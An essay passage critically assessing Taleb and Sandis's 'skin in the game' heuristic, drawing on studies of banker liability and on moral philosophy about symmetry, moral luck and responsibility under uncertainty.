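The best evidence for deterrence comes from a change in marriage law. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) covers New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Bank presidents usually owned a large block of shares, which carried double liability, so a shareholder whose bank failed could lose his investment and then owe the same amount again. Under the old common law, creditors could also take most of what his wife had brought to the marriage. Between 1844 and 1862 all six New England states passed laws that protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married afterwards. Two presidents in the same state could therefore face different losses if their banks failed, depending on when they had married.

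The 1873 sample in the working-paper version, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018), covers 413 of the region's 494 national banks. On average, their loans and securities came to 134% of capital, and the ratio was 9.6 percentage points higher where the president had married under the new law. In the depression that followed the Panic of 1873, banks with such presidents lost about an additional 5% of their capital, and by 1877 their deposits had fallen by an extra 13%. The effects were strongest where the wife came from a richer family.

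Elijah Drew of Boston shows how this could work. He founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in 1872, and his wife inherited $250,000 the following year. He ran the bank recklessly despite the federal examiner's protests, and it collapsed in 1877. The authorities claimed $140,000 from him and recovered nothing. His wife had promised to support the bank but changed her mind when she saw the losses, and then laid claim to some of his remaining assets.

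Presidents who married later might already have been bolder men. They were about ten years younger on average, and many more of them had remarried after a first wife's death. The result holds after Koudijs and colleagues control for age and for the family wealth of husband and wife, and they find no sign that future bankers timed their weddings to suit the law. It is hard to think of a better natural experiment on this question, but it compares more exposure with less, since even the protected presidents could lose their own money.

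A banker exposed to losses may become too cautious and refuse good loans. To check this, Koudijs and colleagues examined whether about 1,000 manufacturing firms had steam engines in 1870, since these were expensive and usually needed credit. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have them, but the share of that capital managed by protected presidents made no difference. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a steam engine is only one kind of investment and the test has few controls.

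The crisis of 2008 seems to point the other way. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined 95 large American banks. They measured each chief executive's exposure at the end of 2006 by the dollars he or she would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. Banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure made bankers careful. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008, and a 2008 return on equity 10.5 points lower. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz instead used the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned, they found no significant link with share returns.

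These executives did not foresee the crash and sell their shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no hedging and little unusual selling, and estimate that the average chief executive lost $31.5 million on his shares (the median loss was $5.1 million). Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held shares and options worth $911.5 million at the end of 2006, less than two years before the bank went bankrupt. But these losses don't include what executives had already cashed in. Koudijs and colleagues cite several studies in which bank managers, including those at Lehman, made more in the years before the failure than they lost in it.

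The two findings are easier to reconcile if we consider what shareholders in an indebted bank can gain and lose. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95, for example, has shares worth 5. If it takes a gamble that leaves its assets at either 108 or 85 with equal probability, the average value of the assets falls to 96.5. But the shareholders benefit, because they end up with either 13 or nothing, an average of 6.5, and the creditors bear the rest of the loss. Under double liability, the shareholders would owe another 5 in the bad case, which would cut their average to 4, so they would turn the gamble down. If they were liable for all the bank's debts, their average would be only 1.5.

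A modern bank chief who owns many shares is therefore in the same position as his shareholders, but not as the depositors and taxpayers who bear the losses beyond the value of the shares. Koudijs and colleagues mention a study of the 1893 crisis which found that banks failed less often when their managers owned more shares. At that time, bank shares still carried double liability and banks had less debt. Both this finding and the New England result fit the explanation. But the explanation doesn't justify the rule as the 2014 paper words it, because executives who lost millions had certainly suffered "some damage".

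Taleb and Sandis foresaw part of this objection. In another footnote they cite research by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate on overconfident chief executives, who invest too much in their own companies and "end up taking more risk because they have skin in the game". They reply that executives as a group still have optionality, that the heuristic may not be sufficient, and that an executive who misunderstands risk is more likely to be ruined. The last point, which is the filter effect again, is weak here because a loss of $5.1 million will not ruin many bank chiefs, and even if it did, the filter would have removed them only after the crisis.

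Recent work on liability is more encouraging. In *Choosing To Fail*, Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee (2026) compare California's state banks, whose shareholders had unlimited liability, with national banks under double liability during the Panic of 1893. They linked the state banks' presidents to census records to measure how much each president personally stood to lose. They conclude that heavy personal exposure can serve the same purpose as modern clawbacks and encourage a bank to close in an orderly way before it fails. This is a better filter than the one for bad drivers, because the banker leaves before the bank fails. But they also find that such liability makes banks cut lending more sharply in a downturn, which hurts borrowers who had no part in the risk.

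Clawbacks themselves have been tested less. An American rule that took effect in October 2022 requires listed companies to recover executive pay that was based on misstated accounts. The University at Buffalo (2025) reports research finding that the rule improved companies' financial reporting, and the University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) adds that chief executives' pay did not rise to compensate. But because the rule applies only to misstated accounts, an executive who takes a terrible risk and reports it accurately keeps his bonus.

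A bill before the US Senate comes closer to the heuristic. Jones (2026), in *Mapping Bank Exec Clawback Risk Ahead Of Revived Bill*, reports that 14 senators from both parties reintroduced it in March 2026. The bill would require the federal deposit insurer to recover some or all of the last three years' pay from senior executives of failed banks with at least $10 billion in assets. Three years is short compared with the usual wait for a tail event. If each period in the payoff model is a year, the ruinous strategy produces 19 good years on average before the loss, so the agent would keep about five-sixths of what he had earned.

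### Can anything replace it?

Taleb and Sandis write that there is "no possible risk management method that can replace skin in the game" when an agent hides risks in an opaque system. None of the bank studies can confirm this, because they show at most that more exposure of the right kind reduces risk, not that other methods can't replace it.

The claim covers only cases where opacity remains, so transparency, which removes it, is not quite a counterexample. Safety regulation is a stronger candidate because it can require a precaution regardless of the owner's wealth. Taleb and Sandis would answer that the builder can fool the inspector, which is sometimes true. But the owner of a nuclear plant can lose only a small fraction of what other people would lose in a meltdown, so if such plants are run safely, something other than the owner's exposure must be much of the reason.

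The clearest counterexample to the claim that skin in the game is necessary comes from the paper itself. Taleb and Sandis advise that where skin in the game cannot be enforced, "we should change the system to lower the consequences of errors". A limit on the size of a bank, or on how much of its money a pension fund may give to any one manager, does this. Such a limit needs no estimate of the odds, and it works even if the manager has nothing at stake. Oz could still cheat a pension fund that had given him 1% of its money, but he could not ruin it. The claim of necessity is therefore too strong. It is more plausible where nobody can cap the harm in advance, but there the harm is also most likely to exceed anything the risk taker could lose.

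## The moral argument from symmetry

Taleb and Sandis would object to a pension fund manager who kept the gains from a risk and left the losses to his clients, even if capping the losses protected the fund as well as making him share them would. They think this arrangement is unfair as well as dangerous. They argue that many moral traditions object to people who take benefits for themselves while imposing the harms on others, and that any acceptable moral theory must therefore respect this objection. So we should be suspicious of anyone who appeals to a theory to justify such an arrangement.

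### What the traditions have in common

Taleb and Sandis list five principles. Exodus has "an eye for an eye", and Leviticus has the command to love your neighbour as yourself. The silver rule, which they trace to Isocrates and Hillel the Elder, is not to do to others what you would not want done to you. The golden rule, in Matthew's gospel, is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. Kant's formula of universal law is to act only on a principle that you could also will everyone to follow.

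Taleb and Sandis concede that none of the five principles works as worded. The golden rule, for instance, seems to let a man kiss a stranger because he would like the stranger to kiss him. They rely instead on a "spirit of symmetry" behind the principles. They also find this spirit in social contract theory, where people exchange benefits, in consequentialism, which puts the overall good above the agent's own, and in virtue ethics, which looks for a mean between excess and deficiency.

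Most of these principles stop people from treating themselves as special, but that is weaker than requiring them to have skin in the game. A doctor who follows the golden rule asks whether she would want the treatment if she were the patient, and she can answer honestly without running any risk herself. A consequentialist cares how large the benefits and harms are, not whether the same person gets both, so he would allow a one-sided risk that did enough good. To require real rather than imagined exposure, Taleb and Sandis need to add that people are bad at imagining others' losses when they profit from ignoring them. This is plausible and a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that everyone who lacks exposure acts wrongly.

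Taleb and Sandis also use symmetry to tell egoists from altruists. Psychological egoists hold that people always do what they most desire, even when they help others, which makes altruism hard to identify from motives. Taleb and Sandis instead look at who bears the downside of an action.

| | No skin in the game | Skin in one's own game | Skin in someone else's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Keeps the rewards of a risk and passes on the cost | Bears the cost of his own risks | Pays a cost for someone else's benefit |
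| Character of the act | Selfish | Neither selfish nor selfless | Selfless |
| Kind of morality | Individualistic | Conventional | Based on others |

Taleb and Sandis think most people's actions belong in the middle column, between Ayn Rand's defence of selfishness on the left and Christian, socialist and utilitarian ideals of self-sacrifice on the right. They also think both sides fool themselves, because Rand's heroes would never ask others to take a risk they wouldn't take themselves, and officials with nothing at stake run most welfare states.

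The table fits a banker whose bonus can never be negative, but it fits those officials less well. A civil servant on a fixed salary who approves a drug loses little if it kills people, so he has no skin in the game. But he also gains little if it works, so it is odd to call him selfish. The selfless column can also mislead. A man who speeds through red lights to reach a drowning child may be a hero, but he endangers pedestrians who gain nothing from the rescue.

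### The driver and the surgeon

Sharing a risk is neither necessary nor sufficient for imposing it fairly on others. A man who races down a winding road for fun wrongs the people he might hit, even if he is more likely to die than they are. A surgeon runs no comparable risk when she operates, but she does not wrong her patient if he has agreed to the operation, it is worth having, and she performs it carefully.

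Taleb and Sandis can answer the driving case by repeating that exposure is not sufficient. This avoids a contradiction but does not explain why the driver acts wrongly. He wrongs the pedestrian because he endangers her life for his own amusement and without her agreement, whether or not he is at risk himself.

Taleb and Sandis respond to the surgical case by arguing that a surgeon need not risk the same kind of harm as her patient. In their later essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, they argue that if she had no licence or reputation to lose, nothing would stop her from using patients as guinea pigs to advance her research. They admit that nobody can straightforwardly equate one person's health with another's career, and ask only that the surgeon's possible loss rise in proportion to the patient's.

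This covers ordinary surgery, but suppose a surgeon about to retire volunteers at a remote clinic where no regulator or newspaper will hear of her mistakes. She has almost nothing to lose. If her patients consent and she operates as carefully as ever, she does not wrong them. They would still be wise to prefer a surgeon who could lose her licence, because they cannot judge the quality of her care themselves. A surgeon's exposure to loss gives patients a reason to trust her, but the operation is permissible because of their consent, its likely benefit and her care.

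The legal scholar George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, used a different kind of symmetry to explain when people must pay for the injuries they cause. On his account, a victim is entitled to compensation if the injury came from a risk of a greater degree and a different order than any the victim imposed in return. A pilot endangers the people on the ground, who do not endanger him, so he is liable if his plane falls on them. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither is liable for a collision unless he was negligent. Motorists also endanger each other about equally, but a negligent driver imposes more risk than the others.

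The pilot would probably die in the crash, so he has as much skin in the game as the heuristic could require. Fletcher still holds him liable because the people below pose no such danger to him. Fletcher's reasoning explains the reckless driver better than the heuristic does, since a pedestrian can do very little harm to a driver.

Fletcher also separates who must pay from who did wrong. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The court agreed that he had acted reasonably but still made the ship's owners pay $500 for the damage to the dock. Taleb and Sandis could similarly hold that imposing a one-sided risk may be permissible as long as you bear any resulting loss. That would be easier to defend than their claim that the heuristic holds "regardless of context".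 Fletcher argues that where people endanger one another equally, making them pay for every accident merely replaces a risk of injury with a risk of liability.

Fletcher contrasted his account of reciprocity with a test of reasonableness, under which victims bear their own losses if the activity that caused them does more good than harm overall. Looking back on the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) described reciprocity as Kantian and reasonableness as utilitarian. If he is right, symmetry favors one moral theory over another, and Taleb and Sandis cannot present it as a neutral constraint on all of them.

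Reciprocity alone would also put the surgeon in the same class as the pilot, because patients do not endanger surgeons. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for the reciprocity test. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk and how the activity's benefits are distributed. Slavny is writing about compensation, but the same considerations separate the surgeon from the driver. The driver could have avoided the risk by slowing down, and the pedestrian gets nothing from the speeding, whereas the patient receives the main benefit of the operation.

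### Two equally reckless drivers

Philosophers call it moral luck when we judge someone partly on something outside his control, such as whether a pedestrian steps in front of his car. Taleb and Sandis consider two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. They ascribe to the philosopher Bernard Williams the view that the unlucky driver is guilty of something morally worse, and to Kantians the view that both are guilty only of reckless driving. They call both views confused, because they think a reckless driver takes on the risk of manslaughter. They therefore agree with the Kantians that the two drivers are equally guilty, but they raise the lucky driver's guilt to the level of the other's.

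This account simplifies Williams. The reckless driver comes from Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979). Nagel saw a morally significant difference between reckless driving and manslaughter, but could not reconcile it with the principle that people are to blame only for what they control. Williams's example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and who rightly feels a kind of regret that a bystander would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025), Williams later accepted that morality, as Kantians understand it, excludes luck. He concluded that morality in this sense is not the supreme value.

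Taleb and Sandis support their argument with the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's discussion of arson in the *Philosophy of Right*. A fire may fail to catch, or it may spread further than the arsonist meant, but he cannot plead bad luck, because "to act is to expose oneself to bad luck". This is a good answer to the driver who kills and then blames chance, but it does not show that the driver who hits nobody is equally guilty. In the preceding paragraph of the book, Hegel writes that a criminal benefits if his act has few bad consequences, and that the full consequences of a crime count as part of it; on that view, the driver who hits nobody is responsible for less.

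There are better arguments for equal guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Zimmerman's proposal that the unlucky person is responsible for more things but is not more blameworthy. The unlucky driver is responsible for a death, but he is no worse a person than the lucky one. The encyclopedia also reports experiments by Kneer and Machery, in which people who compared two cases that differed only in outcome tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they assumed the agent had been more negligent. A fund's clients also usually see only one outcome. If they reason the same way, they will find negligence in a manager whose gamble failed and overlook it in one whose identical gamble has not failed yet.

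The drivers' equal guilt is a problem for the heuristic, because exposure to outcomes penalises only the driver who kills someone. The lucky driver goes unpunished, as does a fund manager whose ruinous strategy happens to last until he retires.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), suggests a way to reconcile the two. He imagines that Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits his target and is executed for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis finds that neither what they deserve nor the aims of deterrence and public safety justify the difference. But he argues that the law may still be treating them alike, because it enters both in the same lottery.

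Suppose the law made anyone who attempted murder draw straws, with odds of execution that matched the danger to his victim. If the victim had faced an 80% risk of death, eight of ten straws would mean execution. Equally guilty people would then face equal odds, although only some of them would die. Now suppose officials instead re-enacted the crime and executed the criminal if the victim's stand-in died. They could skip the re-enactment and use the original crime as the draw, executing the criminal if his real victim died. Lewis says the law already does exactly this.

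On this reading, both reckless drivers ran the same risk of a heavy penalty and one of them lost. The lottery suits Taleb and Sandis's heuristic unusually well because it works without anyone measuring the risk, which they need when the odds are opaque. If a driver had a 1% chance of killing someone, he automatically had a 1% chance of the heavy penalty, even if no court could work out the figure.

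However, the lottery matches the odds but not necessarily the stakes. A manager who forfeits a bonus when his clients lose their savings has faced the same probability of a much smaller loss. Lewis also designed the lottery for people who had knowingly and wrongfully endangered someone, whereas the heuristic also exposes careful people and people who didn't know they were running a risk. Their losses may be fair, but they can't be a punishment. Even for the guilty, Lewis doubted that the lottery was just, writing, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

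### Acting without knowing

Taleb and Sandis argue that people who cause a disaster cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have foreseen it, if they knew what kind of action they were taking. Someone who runs a red light every day, for example, cannot call an eventual death bad luck. If one in a thousand actions of a certain type ends in tragedy, a person cannot justify performing thousands of them by saying that each is almost certainly safe. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one tragedy is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, in a thousand attempts and more than 99% in 5,000.

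The arithmetic refutes the excuse, but it does not show that the actions were wrong. A surgeon who performs a thousand operations, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, also has a 63% chance of losing at least one patient, and nobody thinks she should stop if the operations save many more. The argument is stronger where a single failure would end everything. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Sandis and Taleb give the example of a small risk of extinction. If people take that risk often enough, extinction becomes nearly certain. The 2014 paper also includes a general principle that the acceptable probability of a harm shrinks as the harm grows. This is sensible, but applying it requires knowing the probability, which opacity hides.

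Philosophers disagree about what people ought to do when they lack information. Taleb and Sandis illustrate the dispute with a question from Jonathan Dancy: if somebody was buried alive in your garden during the night without your knowledge, would it be wrong of you to leave for a two-week holiday?

Objectivists hold that you ought to do whatever is in fact best, so you ought to stay and dig. Awkwardly, this means people can never be sure what their duty is. Subjectivists hold that you ought to do what you believe is best, so you may go. Prospectivists hold that you ought to do what it is most reasonable to expect will be best. They would also let you go, unless you had heard muffled cries and persuaded yourself that they came from a fox. In that case, prospectivists would say you ought to look, while subjectivists would still have to let you leave.

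Taleb and Sandis call this dispute "pragmatically irrelevant". They think the three camps use "ought" in different senses, and that the useful question is when people are liable for choices made under uncertainty. Skin in the game is meant to answer that question. But their account of liability depends on the dispute. They write that bad luck is no excuse "when it could have been reasonably foreseen", and that people are responsible for what they ought to have known. This is close to the prospectivist standard, by which the holidaymaker who ignored the cries is to blame but the one who heard nothing is not.

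Settling who is liable for a decision also leaves open what that person ought to do. Suppose an engineer is in charge of a dam during a flood. Opening one of its two gates will save the town below and opening the other will drown it, but she can't tell which is which. If she leaves both shut, the water will ruin some farmland and kill nobody. An objectivist would say that she ought to open the gate that will save the town, and a prospectivist that she ought to leave both shut. She has every reason to choose well, because her family lives in the town and she accepts full responsibility for the result, but neither fact settles which view is correct.

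Taleb and Sandis add that, strictly speaking, the heuristic is about dispositions, not actions. But the engineer already has the right disposition and still has to decide about the gates. They make a more modest claim in The Philosophers' Magazine, where they call the dispute important, leave it unresolved, and offer their rule as a constraint that holds whichever view of obligation is correct.
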